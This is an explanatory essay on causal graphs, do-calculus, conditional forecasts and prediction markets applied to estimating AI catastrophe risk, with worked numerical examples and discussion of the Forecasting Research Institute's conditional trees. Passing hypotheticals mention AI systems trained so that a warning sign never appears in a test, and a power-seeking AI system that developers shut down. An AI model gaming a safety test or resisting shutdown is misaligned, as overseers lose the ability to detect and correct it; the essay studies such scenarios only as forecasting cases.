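The value of 10 units for control of H assumes that someone can set "alignment is hard" to false. Research might do that if the phrase means that the methods available in 2030 will not be good enough, but no policy can if it describes what it takes to align any advanced system.

*Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1995) makes claims about causes depend on which decisions are available. In their later paper, they call a variable unresponsive to a set of decisions if its value would be the same whatever one decided. A patient's genotype is unresponsive to the choice of drug, so it has no cause with respect to that choice. If doctors can also offer gene therapy, the genotype does have a cause. Someone drawing an AI risk graph could likewise list the available decisions before asking whether any of them can affect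 whether alignment is hard.

A research programme is a decision of this kind. Suppose it has a one-in-ten chance of making alignment easy if it would otherwise have been hard. The probability that alignment is hard then falls from 0.4 to 0.36, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 15% to 14%. Setting H to false would instead give 5%. If the research also helps companies to build more dangerous systems, and so makes catastrophe a tenth more likely whether alignment is hard or easy, the probability of catastrophe is 15.4%, which is higher than without the programme even though alignment is more likely to be easy.

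Shachter and Heckerman call an action a direct intervention on a variable only if all its other effects pass through that variable. They compare actions that fail this condition to the story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for wealth and receives it through the death of his son. The wish affects his happiness by a route other than his wealth. Another of their examples is a software upgrade that fixes the known bugs and introduces new ones. The philosopher James Woodward sets a similar condition and adds that the intervention must not be correlated with other causes of the outcome.

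A further problem with "Competition is low" is that it can come about in several ways. Companies could agree to delay their releases, or one company could buy the rest. Suppose catastrophe has a probability of 10% after an agreement and 18% after a takeover, and that when competition is low, a takeover is the cause in four cases out of five. The probability of catastrophe given low competition is then 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 18% = 16.4%. If the overall probability is 15%, low competition looks dangerous, even though an agreement would reduce the risk to 10%. The 16.4% figure weights the two routes by how often each leads to low competition, but a government would choose one of them.

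Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines call this an ambiguous manipulation. In their example, lowering total cholesterol affects heart disease differently depending on whether the harmful or the protective kind goes down. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán has made the same objection to asking how many deaths obesity causes, since people can lose weight through diet, exercise or surgery, each with its own effects on health. As with "reduce deception", the remedy is to name the specific action.

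### Conditional trees

The largest published set of conditional estimates about AI catastrophe, in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), includes few such specifications because its purpose was to find good warning signs. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk, and three "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records), between May 2022 and October 2023.

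Each interviewee first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, meaning a population below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. The interviewer then asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly raise that estimate. The researchers used the answers to write 75 precise forecasting questions. After a quick screening, they gave 13 questions to eight superforecasters sceptical of the risk and 11 experts concerned about it. Two of the 13 came from an existing forecasting platform. The superforecasters answered all 13 questions, but each expert answered only three or six, and no question had more than six expert answers.

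For each event, respondents gave its probability and the probability of extinction if it happened. The researchers then calculated a "value of information", which measures how far the answer would move a respondent's belief on average:

VOI = P(E) × KL(P(C | E), P(C)) + P(no E) × KL(P(C | no E), P(C))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Dividing by the respondent's highest possible score gives the share of her uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove. The formula includes no decisions or payoffs, so it does not measure what decision analysts call the value of clairvoyance. It also includes no interventions. The invented warning sign (without the response) scores 4.9% of the maximum in both graphs, even though suppressing it achieves nothing in one of them.

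The researchers also report a relative risk, the probability of extinction given the event divided by the respondent's overall probability of extinction. The average overall probability was 16.8% among the experts and 0.25% among the superforecasters.

| Event | Experts' probability | Experts' relative risk | Superforecasters' probability | Superforecasters' relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems shut many people out of voting, bank accounts or other basics by 2030 | 37% | 1.9 | 16% | 13.4 |
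| Specialists judge extinction-level pathogens feasible by 2030 | 25% | 0.8 | 39% | 1.9 |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI system by 2050 | 54% | 1.4 | 38% | 2.4 |
| No aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070 | 46% | 1.5 | 34% | 0.8 |

The first event is the one the study calls "administrative disempowerment". The experts' relative risk of 1.9 for it mixes evidence with causal effects, so it is not an effect size. McCaslin and colleagues state in a footnote that the links in their trees need not be causal, and that the interviewers did not ask whether they were. (Their glossary is less careful, and describes each node as an event that "affects the likelihood" of the outcome.)

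The wording of the other events makes the causal reading still harder to defend. The question on pathogens depends on the opinions of a panel, so appointing different specialists could change the outcome. The power-seeking event occurs only if developers try to disable or destroy the system, at a cost of more than $5 million. A ban on such shutdowns would prevent the event and presumably increase the danger. Another event requires that AI systems unintentionally kill more than a million people and that a panel then judges that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of a repetition. The relative risk of 23 that superforecasters gave this event therefore reflects both the disaster and the failure to respond.

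"No aligned AGI" moved the two groups' risk estimates in opposite directions. The researchers suggest that the superforecasters took it as a sign that there would be no AGI at all, which would be reassuring. The experts may have pictured a world with only unaligned AGI. Both situations fit the condition, so the relative risk is an average over two very different worlds. Building an aligned system might help in the world with unaligned AGI and be unnecessary in the world without AGI.

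The averages are also fragile. The superforecasters' 13.4 depends heavily on one person, who gave the first event a probability of 0.5% but would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if the event happened. Three of the others would not have changed their estimates. For the experts, the researchers calculated the often-reproduced figures of 31.6% with the event and 14.3% without it by multiplying the whole group's average by the average relative risks of those who had answered the question. Weighted by the event's probability, these two figures average 20.7%, but they should average about 17%, the starting value, so they need correction before they can be used as a probability table.

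In a later survey, seven superforecasters considered all 16 combinations of four events. Their average probability of extinction had risen to 0.94%, mostly because one forecaster had gone from 1% to 4.2%. They would multiply their estimate by 10.7 if all four events happened and by 0.3 if none did. Asking about combinations captures how the warning signs overlap as evidence, but it still does not separate causes from symptoms.

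None of this counts against using the trees to find informative questions. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as popular questions from forecasting platforms (p = 0.025), though only seven or eight superforecasters supplied the ratings. The researchers also planned a separate stage of "risk mitigation forecasts" to ask which policies would most reduce the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* now lists conditional policy forecasts among the institute's work. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened ten questions from the study to the public that August. A screenshot in *Context and Theoretical Foundations* shows the public forecasters giving a 95% probability that a power-seeking system will be shut down before 2050, far above either group in the study. These events won't be settled for years, so nobody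 yet knows whether respondents would revise their beliefs as they predicted.

A relative risk can greatly overstate the effect of a treatment. In any given year, people with high levels of vitamin D are about 56% as likely to die as people with low levels. But those with high levels are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin reduces deaths only a little, if at all. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight uses this comparison in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* to argue against using betting markets to make decisions.

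### Conditional prediction markets

Futarchy is the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to choose policies using conditional prediction markets. Traders in these markets buy contracts that pay out if some outcome occurs, and they get their money back if a stated condition is not met. In Dynomight's example, Robyn Denholm, the chair of Tesla's board, is considering whether to fire Elon Musk. One market predicts Tesla's share price if she fires him, and another predicts it if he stays. Under futarchy, she would choose the option with the higher predicted price.

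Dynomight objects that the prices estimate P(price | fired), whereas Denholm needs P(price | do(fired)). Traders might think a new chief executive would do slightly better, but have heard a rumour that Denholm wants to ruin Musk. If she fires him, the rumour is probably true, and she may damage Tesla as well. The market for a dismissal would then predict a lower price even though the dismissal itself would raise it. Hanson warned in 2013 that prices can be badly distorted if the decision-makers know things that traders do not.

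Dynomight argues, using an example with two coins, that this problem remains even if the market makes the decision and no private motive can influence it. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 for heads, and after a week the organisers flip only the coin with the higher price and refund bets on the other. A trader is sure that coin A lands heads 60% of the time. She thinks that coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails, so A is the better coin to flip. But if other traders are going to discover the truth about B, a contract on B at price *p* returns $1 with probability 0.59 and a refund of *p* with probability 0.41. This is worth more than *p* at any price below $1, so she will bid more for B than for A. According to a theorem in the post, changing the payouts does not help, because traders' beliefs about what would happen in the cancelled cases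 never affect what they earn.

A commenter on the post replied that the argument weakens as a bid comes closer to determining the decision. Suppose there is a 1% chance that medical scans will show amputation to be the best treatment for a patient's cancer. Traders can safely bid up the contract for amputation, because they expect a refund if the scans show otherwise. But if their bids were about to cause the amputation regardless of the scans, they would sell. On this view, the prices of unlikely options are unreliable, but the option with the highest price may still be the best. Dynomight asked where the two-coin example went wrong, and the exchange did not settle the question.

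Randomisation would solve the problem, but it can be expensive. If a lottery decides whether Denholm fires Musk, traders can infer nothing about her motives from his dismissal, and the conditional probability equals the effect. Dynomight suggested committing to occasional random decisions in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022). To keep this affordable, a commenter on *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* suggests running 1,000 markets on different questions and cancelling all but one at random, so that traders can use the same money in all of them. The obstacles are greater for AI risk, because few governments would draw lots over whether to regulate a dangerous technology, and nobody could collect a winning bet on extinction. Without randomisation, analysts can sometimes adjust for common causes, if they know and can measure them.

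The "EDT" in that title is evidential decision theory, which recommends the act you would be most glad to learn you had done. Its rival, causal decision theory, recommends the act with the best effects. Anders_H's *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) describes an election in which the winner makes no difference to the risk of a nuclear attack, yet the probability of an attack is 1/3 given that Hillary Clinton wins and 1/4 given that Jeb Bush wins. A causal decision theorist is indifferent between the candidates, while an evidential one, on this account, mistakenly votes for Bush. Caspar Oesterheld argued in 2017 that futarchy implements evidential decision theory.

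An evidential decision theorist can reply that these examples leave out some of what the agents know. Denholm already knows whether she hates Musk, so her decision to fire him is no further evidence about her motives. Similarly, developers who suppress the warning sign know that it didn't appear because they trained the systems to pass the test. Given that knowledge, their probability of catastrophe is 15%, as the causal graph implies. Both theories then agree that suppressing the sign is pointless, as long as the graph has a separate node for the decision to suppress it.

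This reply defends Denholm's reasoning better than it defends the market, because it does not help traders who lack her knowledge. It also does not resolve cases in which an act is evidence even for the person who performs it. Suppose two AI companies reason so alike that each expects the other to make the same decision about delaying a release, although neither can influence the other. An evidential decision theorist would count the rival's probable delay as a reason to delay, but a causal decision theorist would not, because delaying would not cause the rival to delay. A commenter on *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, apparently Hanson, declines to choose between the theories and asks only that traders and decision-makers use the same kind of conditional probability.

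## What do-calculus needs from a graph

The truncated factorisation gives the effect of an action if every variable in the graph has a probability table. Often some variables have no table, because nobody has measured them or no expert will estimate their probabilities. Pearl introduced the do-calculus in 1995 to deal with such gaps. Its three rules are for rewriting expressions that contain "do". If applying them repeatedly removes every "do", the result is a formula in ordinary conditional probabilities.

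An effect that can be computed in this way is identifiable. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines an effect as identifiable if any two models that satisfy the same assumptions, such as a causal graph, and agree on the observed probabilities must also agree on the effect. Two pairs of researchers proved in 2006 that the rules are complete, which means that if no sequence of rules removes the "do", the effect is not identifiable from that graph.

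### The three rules

Each rule requires that some variables separate two others, which means that every path between the two is blocked. As with the rain and the sprinkler, a common cause or the middle link of a chain blocks a path if its value is known, and a common effect blocks it if neither its own value nor any descendant's is known. X, Y, Z and W below can each be a single variable or a set, and X and W can be empty.

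Rule 1 says when one can ignore an observation:

P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w)

if X and W separate Y from Z after one deletes the arrows into X.

Rule 2 says when seeing is as good as doing:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w)

if X and W separate Y from Z after one deletes the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z.

Rule 3 says when one can ignore an action:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w)

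if X and W separate Y from Z after one deletes the arrows into X and the arrows into Z, except those into any member of Z that is an ancestor of W.

The arrows into X are deleted because somebody is setting X. In Rule 2, deleting the arrows out of Z removes its effects, so any remaining path between Z and Y must run through something else, such as a common cause. If X and W block all of those paths, observing a value of Z gives the same prediction for Y as setting Z to that value. In Rule 3, deleting the arrows into Z leaves only the paths through which setting Z could affect Y.

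The exception in Rule 3 covers cases where an action spoils evidence. Bending a barometer's needle (Z) does not affect whether a storm comes (Y), but it makes a later photograph of the needle (W) worthless for predicting one. Somebody who has the photograph therefore can't ignore the bending.

### Safety investment

Suppose, with invented figures, that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. Laboratories respond to the difficulties they meet, so they invest heavily in safety with probability 0.8 if alignment is hard and 0.2 if it is easy. The probability of catastrophe depends on both:

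| | Laboratories invest heavily | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard | 30% | 40% |
| Alignment is easy | 2% | 5% |

Investment reduces the risk in both rows. But laboratories that invest are usually the ones facing hard alignment, so learning of the investment (S) raises the credence in hard alignment (H) from 0.5 to 0.8. The probabilities of catastrophe (C) are then:

P(C | S) = 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 2% = 24.4%

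P(C | no S) = 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%

To find what investment does, start from the causal graph, which has arrows from H to S, from H to C and from S to C. Ordinary probability allows one to split the effect by whether alignment is hard or easy, writing h for either case:

P(C | do(S)) = the sum over h of P(C | do(S), h) × P(h | do(S))

Rule 3 turns P(h | do(S)) into P(h). Without the arrow from H to S, the only path between them runs through their common effect, C, which nobody has observed. Rule 2 turns P(C | do(S), h) into P(C | S, h). Without the arrow from S to C, the only path between them is S ← H → C, and knowing h blocks it. The "do" has now gone:

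P(C | do(S)) = the sum over h of P(C | S, h) × P(h)

This formula, called back-door adjustment, gives 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2% = 16% if somebody makes the laboratories invest, and 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5% if somebody stops them. It uses the same four risks as before and changes only the weights on hard and easy alignment. Before any news, the probability of catastrophe is 18.2%. Someone who hears that laboratories are investing heavily should therefore become more worried, but should still want them to invest.

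A back-door path starts with an arrow pointing into the first variable, as in S ← H → C. Adjustment works for any set of variables that blocks every back-door path and contains no descendants of the variable being set. Adjusting for a descendant can hide the effect. For example, if investment works by finding flaws before release, comparing laboratories that found equally many flaws will make the investment look useless.

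The derivation did not use Rule 1. That rule would apply if the graph also contained a warning sign that depended only on whether alignment is hard, since the sign would add no information once that was known.

### The same rules applied to support arrows

A colleague draws the same three claims as an argument. Heavy investment is a reason to think that alignment is hard, and both claims bear on catastrophe, so the arrows run from S to H, from S to C and from H to C. In the tables, the probability of hard alignment is 0.8 with heavy investment and 0.2 without it, and every joint probability is the same as in the causal graph.

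The mathematics allows the colleague to apply the do-calculus. Deleting the arrows out of S leaves S with no arrows, so the condition for Rule 2 holds and P(C | do(S)) equals P(C | S). The rules return 24.4% with investment and 12% without, as though investing in safety doubled the risk. But Pearl's theorem covers only intervention probabilities that are compatible with the graph, and the colleague never claimed that his arrows described any interventions. In *Position*, Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025) quote the researcher Taco Cohen's joking definition of a causal Bayesian network as a Bayesian network with the word "causal" in front. They think it may be the most rigorous definition available, because the mathematical object is the same in both cases.

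With three variables all joined to one another, there are six ways to direct the arrows without making a cycle. All six fit the same credences, yet they give three different answers about investment:

| Position of investment in the graph | Number of graphs | Risk if somebody makes laboratories invest | Risk if somebody stops them |
|---|---|---|---|
| After hard alignment, before catastrophe | 1 | 16% | 22.5% |
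| Before both | 2 | 24.4% | 12% |
| After catastrophe | 3 | 18.2% | 18.2% |

Only the graph in the top row matches the story about how laboratories decide, and someone has to know that story to choose it.

### Why agreement on credences is not enough

The causal hierarchy theorem shows that this example is typical. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) starts from Pearl's division of questions into three layers: seeing (what an observation implies), doing (what an action would bring about) and imagining (what would have happened if things had gone differently). A structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its parents and some background noise, determines the answers in all three layers. The theorem states that for almost every such model, the answers in a lower layer do not determine those in a higher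 one. "Almost every" means that exceptions exist, but a model picked at random has probability zero of being one.

Ibeling and Icard, two members of the same team, used topology to reach a similar result in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021). They show that causal inference without substantive assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, which in topology means a negligibly small one. They also conclude that no amount of observed data could verify the assumptions that would make causal inference valid.

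Causal inference is still possible under the theorem, because a causal graph is the kind of assumption it requires. But the theorem limits what expert surveys can achieve. Two forecasters could agree on every conditional probability in a graph of AI risk and still disagree about the effect of every policy. Asking them for more conditional probabilities would not reveal the disagreement, because their answers would still match.

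The statistician Philip Dawid (2010) argues in *Beware of the DAG!* that researchers who use directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to infer causes from independences in observed data need to justify that step far more explicitly than they usually do. Dawid wants a clear separation between the formal language of causation and the intuitive assumptions that people bring to it. He uses the term "reification" for reading an arrow as a cause merely because somebody drew it.

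One way to make the assumptions explicit is to add a switch to the graph. *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014), also by Dawid, gives a variable that somebody might set an extra parent, whose value is either "idle" or the setting that somebody imposes. The three rules then become ordinary statements of independence. In the safety example they come down to two questions that an expert could answer without knowing any graph theory:

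- Does a law that forces laboratories to invest change the probability that alignment is hard?
- If laboratories invest and alignment is hard, does it matter for catastrophe whether they chose to invest or the law made them?

A "no" to the first question justifies using Rule 3 in the derivation, and a "no" to the second (and to the same question for easy alignment) justifies using Rule 2. The second "no" is less certain, because laboratories forced to invest might spend the money on paperwork. Adding the switch to the colleague's argument graph gives law → investment → hard alignment, which would mean that passing a law makes alignment harder. He would presumably reject that immediately.

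### Causal inference without the do-operator

Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner argue that causal questions need no special notation. They are responding to a long dispute between Pearl, who holds that statistics must add a do-operator, and the statistician Andrew Gelman, who is baffled that Pearl puts statistical problems in a causal structure. They think Pearl and Gelman disagree mainly about what "statistical" means. Pearl is right if the word covers only associations among observed variables, but if it covers any probability model, one can model the world after an intervention alongside the observed world and answer causal questions by ordinary conditioning.

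In an example from Mlodozeniec and colleagues, people with severe headaches take more aspirin and also have longer headaches, so higher doses can be associated with longer headaches even if aspirin works. One Bayesian network represents the people in a survey, who choose their own doses, and a second represents people who are assigned a dose. In the second network, no arrow runs from severity to dose. The two networks share the parameters that describe how severity and dose affect the headache's length, so the survey also provides information about what happens when doses are assigned.

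The same method gives the same answer for safety investment. In one network the laboratories choose whether to invest, while in the other their investment is set by law. If both networks use the same probability of hard alignment and the same four risks of catastrophe, the second gives a 16% probability of catastrophe with investment and 22.5% without.

The causal assumptions are still there, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues acknowledge. In the aspirin example, they assume that severity has the same distribution in both worlds, that the drug works the same way in both, and that the assigned dose does not depend on severity. They also warn against overlooking a hidden common cause. For example, people with a fever might take a different dose, and the fever might indicate a type of headache that responds differently to aspirin. Another mistake they warn against is treating a step in the drug's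 action as a common cause. Aspirin works partly by changing prostaglandin levels, and a model that made these levels independent of the assigned dose would leave out most of the drug's benefit.

Their method makes it harder to mistake a support arrow for a causal one, because an author must draw a second network and decide what stays the same in it. It also works for policies that change a variable's probability without fixing its value. For example, a subsidy might raise the probability of heavy investment from 0.8 to 0.9 if alignment is hard and from 0.2 to 0.6 if it is easy. With the other tables unchanged, the probability of catastrophe would then fall from 18.2% to 17.1%.

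### When experts supply every table

Researchers test for identifiability to learn whether they can calculate an intervention's effect from the data they have. A medical researcher, for example, might want to know whether records of patients who chose their own treatment can replace an experiment. Nobody has records of AI catastrophes, so an analyst has to ask experts for every number. If the experts supply a conditional probability table for each variable in a causal graph, the analyst can calculate the effect of any intervention without checking whether it is identifiable.

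The graph still shows which numbers to ask the experts for. Back-door adjustment for safety investment uses the probability that alignment is hard and the four risks of catastrophe. It does not use the 0.8 and 0.2, so the experts need to predict how laboratories will behave only if the policy works by influencing them, as the subsidy does.

It also shows which missing variables would make the answer wrong. Suppose half of all laboratories have careful leaders. If alignment is hard, careful leaders invest heavily with probability 0.96 and the others with probability 0.64. Careful leaders also avoid reckless releases, so the risk of catastrophe is 22% under them and 42% under the others, whether or not they invest. Among laboratories that invest, 60% have careful leaders, and the risk is 0.6 × 22% + 0.4 × 42% = 30%. Among those that do not, 10% have careful leaders, and the risk is 0.1 × 22%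 + 0.9 × 42% = 40%. These figures match the top row of the original table, but here investment has no effect on the risk, which would be 32% whether investment were forced or forbidden.

An expert who gave 30% and 40% might have had either story in mind. The analyst has to ask what else differs between laboratories that invest and those that don't, and add a node for any answer that also affects the risk. An unmeasured common cause is less of an obstacle here than in medicine, since experts can estimate its table like any other. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out more generally that a Bayesian with a complete model can draw conclusions about an effect that is not identifiable, though some uncertainty would remain even with unlimited data of the observed kind. A common cause that nobody thought of is a worse problem, because the model has no node or table for it.

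Experiments on existing AI systems can supply some of the tables, but whether the results carry over to later systems also depends on the graph. Pearl gives the example of applying the results of a Los Angeles trial to New York. If New Yorkers are older, one should weight the effect in each age group by that group's share of New York's population. If the cities instead have the same age distribution but differ in language skills, which matter only as a sign of age, one should use the Los Angeles result unchanged. The data could look alike in both cases, but reweighting would be wrong in the second.

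Analysts can also avoid adjustment by asking for the intervention probability directly: "If a law required every laboratory to invest heavily in safety, how likely would a catastrophe be?" The expert then has to allow for common causes in her head, where nobody can check her reasoning, and she may instead estimate how likely a catastrophe would be if she learned that laboratories were investing heavily. But her answer can include effects that the graph omits, such as money wasted on paperwork. If it is far from 16%, either the graph lacks something or she has misunderstood the question, and asking her why should show which.

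### Bounds on effects that cannot be identified

Even when an effect is not identifiable, the observed probabilities rule out some values. Suppose an analyst knows only the joint probabilities of investment and catastrophe, and allows for hidden common causes of any strength. Laboratories choose to invest in half of all cases. In 12.2% of all cases they invest and a catastrophe follows, and in 6% they don't invest and a catastrophe follows. A law requiring investment would change nothing in the half where laboratories would have invested anyway. In the other half, a catastrophe could follow in anywhere from none to all of the cases. The risk under the law is therefore between 12.2% and 62.2%. By the same reasoning, the risk under a law forbidding investment is between 6% and 56%. Because these ranges overlap, the analyst can't tell whether investment helps.

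The ranges narrow if we also assume that investment never turns a safe outcome into a catastrophe. Requiring investment then cannot raise the risk above the present 18.2%, so the range for requiring it becomes 12.2% to 18.2%. Forbidding investment cannot lower the risk below 18.2%, so the range for forbidding it becomes 18.2% to 56%.

In larger graphs a computer has to find the bounds. *Structural Causal Models Are (Solvable by) Credal Networks* (Zaffalon, Antonucci and Cabañas, 2020) does this with credal networks, which are Bayesian networks whose tables can hold sets of probabilities instead of single numbers. The method finds every set of probabilities for the hidden variables that would reproduce the observed ones, then finds the lowest and highest effect that these allow. The two are equal if the effect is identifiable. The paper notes that most research has concentrated on identifiable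 effects, although unidentifiable ones are far more common.

Bounds can also expose inconsistencies in experts' answers. An expert who accepts the figures above but says that a law requiring investment would reduce the risk to 10% contradicts herself, unless she thinks investment under the law would work better than voluntary investment.

### Feedback loops

Standard do-calculus assumes a graph without cycles, but AI developers react to events and to one another, which creates cycles. For example, investment in safety prevents incidents, and incidents prompt laboratories to invest more. A graph with arrows in both directions between "investment" and "incidents" is not a Bayesian network, so its conditional probability tables can't simply be multiplied together to get a joint distribution. *Causal Calculus in the Presence of Cycles, Latent Confounders and Selection Bias* (2019) extends the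 three rules of do-calculus to graphs with cycles, using a stricter test of separation.

A simpler remedy is to give each variable a date. *Causal analysis, Correlation-Response, and Dynamic cavity* (Aurell and Del Ferraro, 2015) lets each variable depend on its parents' values one step earlier. It defines the effect of an intervention as the state the system settles into while the intervened variable is held fixed. In a model of AI risk, "investment" becomes "investment in the first year", "investment in the second year" and so on. The arrows run only forward in time, so the cycle disappears and the ordinary rules apply.

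An author who adds dates to a graph must also say how long an intervention lasts. Suppose the probability of a serious incident is 20% in a year when laboratories invest heavily and 60% in any other year. Laboratories invest heavily with probability 80% in the year after an incident and 30% in the year after a quiet one. In the long run, they invest heavily in half of all years, and incidents happen in 40% of years. A permanent requirement to invest heavily would cut the probability of an incident to 20% in every year. A one-year requirement would have the same effect in that year, but because an incident would be less likely, the probability of heavy investment in the following year would fall to 40%. The probability of an incident in that following year would then be 44%, higher than the 40% expected without any intervention.

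## Independent evidence, independent causes and shared uncertainty

A missing arrow in a causal model means that there is no direct causal link between two variables, while in a belief network it means only that one claim adds nothing to the credence in another once the parents are known. Confusing the two is most likely to cause mistakes where several arrows meet at one box, because independent causes and independent pieces of evidence need different graphs.

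### Two signs of one hypothesis

Hard alignment and competition between companies could both contribute to a catastrophe. If they are otherwise unrelated, a causal model can leave them unconnected, like rain and the sprinkler within a given season. Two signs of one hypothesis are correlated until we know whether the hypothesis is true, as the barometer and the storm were until we knew the pressure. Yet people who diagram an argument often draw an arrow from each reason to the claim, which is the layout for independent causes.

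The analyst with a credence of 0.4 in hard alignment (H) can show what this costs. She now watches for two warning signs in separate tests. Each appears with probability 0.8 if alignment is hard and 0.2 if it is not, and once she knows which is the case, one result tells her nothing about the other. Each sign has an overall probability of 0.44. The probability that both appear is

0.4 × 0.8² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.28

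If she draws the signs as unconnected parents of H, the graph gives them a joint probability of 0.44 × 0.44, or 19.4%. The gap between the two figures is 0.4 × 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.2)², which is her credence in H, times one minus that credence, times the square of the difference H makes to each sign's probability. The gap disappears only if she is certain about H or the signs have no bearing on it. Any two signs of this kind that are worth including are therefore correlated.

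The mistake also gives her the wrong credence in H when she has seen the first sign, before she knows whether the second has appeared. Her credence in H should be 91.4% if both signs appear, 40% if only one does and 4% if neither does. Even if she enters these values correctly in the table for H, the graph with unconnected signs still puts the probability of the second sign at 44%, when it should now be 64%. It therefore raises her credence in H to 62.6% instead of 72.7%.

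She can repair the graph by adding an arrow from the first sign to the second and giving the second sign a probability of 64% if the first appears and 29% if it does not. The belief network is then correct, but the new arrow is not causal, since faking the first sign would not affect the second. Alternatively, she can reverse the original two arrows so that they run from H to the signs. The signs then need no arrow between them, and the network needs five numbers instead of seven.

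### Safeguards with a shared unknown

Two events can be correlated in somebody's credences even if no event in the world links them. Suppose a laboratory has two safeguards built by the same untested method. The method's failure rate is either 0.1 or 0.5, and the laboratory's engineer finds the two values equally likely. Whatever the rate is, the safeguards fail independently of each other. Each has a 30% probability of failing, so it is tempting to put the probability that both fail at 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. But the engineer should work out the answer for each rate and then average:

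0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.13

If the first safeguard fails, she has reason to suspect the rate is 0.5, and her probability that the second will fail rises from 30% to 43%. If somebody deliberately disables the first safeguard, she learns nothing about the rate, and her probability that the second will fail stays at 30%.

This is state-of-knowledge dependence, which Apostolakis and Kaplan described in 1981 in work on risk calculations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, explains in its guidance document NUREG-1855 why it matters for reactors. Engineers usually estimate the failure rate of one pump from experience with all similar pumps, so if the estimate is too low for one, it is too low for all of them. In the guidance's example, a system fails when two parallel valves both fail to open. Each valve's failure probability averages 0.0015, and squaring this gives 2.3 failures per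 million demands. Using the data of Apostolakis and Kaplan, however, the average of the squared probability is 6 per million, about 2.7 times as high. The difference is the variance of the estimate, since

E(X²) = E(X)² + variance of X

where E stands for the average. The error therefore grows with the engineers' uncertainty, and it also grows with the number of components that must fail together. It can spread to the rest of a model as well, because analysts routinely discard combinations of failures that look too rare to matter. If they ignore the shared unknown, they may discard one that does matter.

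The NRC warns against confusing this dependence with common-cause failure, in which a single event such as a flood disables several components. A flood wall would make joint failures rarer. With better data on valves, the engineers would know which rate to use and the correlation in their estimates would shrink, although the valves would be no more reliable. A model may need to account for both kinds of dependence separately.

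Layered defences against AI catastrophe raise both problems. *What are the odds?* (2025) examines a model with four layers of protection and points out that if two layers are not independent, one may be missing whenever the other is. An analyst who counts four layers may then have only two. That problem comes from dependence between the layers themselves, but the engineer's example shows that four layers can be weaker than they look even if they never influence each other. If each has the unknown failure rate above, all four fail with probability 3.1%, whereas raising 0.3 to the fourth power gives 0.8%.

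### Six stages and the chain rule

The same effect is larger in a long chain of premises. Suppose a catastrophe requires six stages. An author thinks that either each stage has a probability of 0.9 or each has a probability of 0.4, depending on a fact she doesn't know, such as how capable AI systems will become. She finds both cases equally likely. The probability of all six stages happening is 53.1% in the first case and 0.4% in the second, which averages to 26.8%. If she instead averages the probabilities for each stage first, she gets 0.65 per stage, and 0.65⁶ is only 7.5%.

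This does not mean that multiplying is wrong. The chain rule holds for any claims, however strongly they depend on each other, as long as each probability is conditional on all the earlier claims being true. The author's mistake was to use 0.65 six times. Each stage that happens is evidence that she is in the more dangerous case, so her probability for the next one should rise:

| Stage | Credence, before this stage, that the stages have probability 0.9 | Probability of this stage, given all earlier ones |
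|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 65% |
| 2 | 69% | 75% |
| 3 | 84% | 82% |
| 4 | 92% | 86% |
| 5 | 96% | 88% |
| 6 | 98% | 89% |

The product of the right-hand column is also 26.8%. An author whose probabilities are truly conditional has therefore already accounted for the shared unknown. Giving them is difficult because she has to imagine that five stages have happened and ask what else would then probably be true.

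### The multiple stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver described six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him a 2% chance. Six stages at 50% each would give 1.6%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, made this forecast his main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. The alleged fallacy is to split an outcome into stages, give each one a reasonable-looking probability and multiply them into a very small number. Someone could use this method to make almost any outcome look improbable.

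Yudkowsky sees three faults in such arguments. The first, which Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, is that people multiply absolute probabilities instead of conditional ones. He suspects that Silver pictured the later primaries using his existing view of Trump, rather than the view Silver would hold after watching Trump win the early ones. Even people who know to use conditional probabilities find it hard to update far enough on something they only imagine. The second fault is to treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. The third is that people avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so each extra stage lowers the answer. If someone splits a stage with a probability of 0.6 into two equally probable stages, each needs a probability of about 0.77 to leave the product unchanged. Giving each 0.6 lowers the product to 0.36, even though the only change is a more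 detailed description.

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* is more careful about where Silver went wrong. His low forecast may have been reasonable in advance, since Trump's nomination surprised many people. But his figures implied that if Trump passed the first four stages, he would have only a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) of passing the last two, even though he would by then have shown that the usual expectations did not apply to him. If the conditional probabilities for the last stages were too low, so was the overall forecast, unless Silver had overestimated the probabilities for the early stages.

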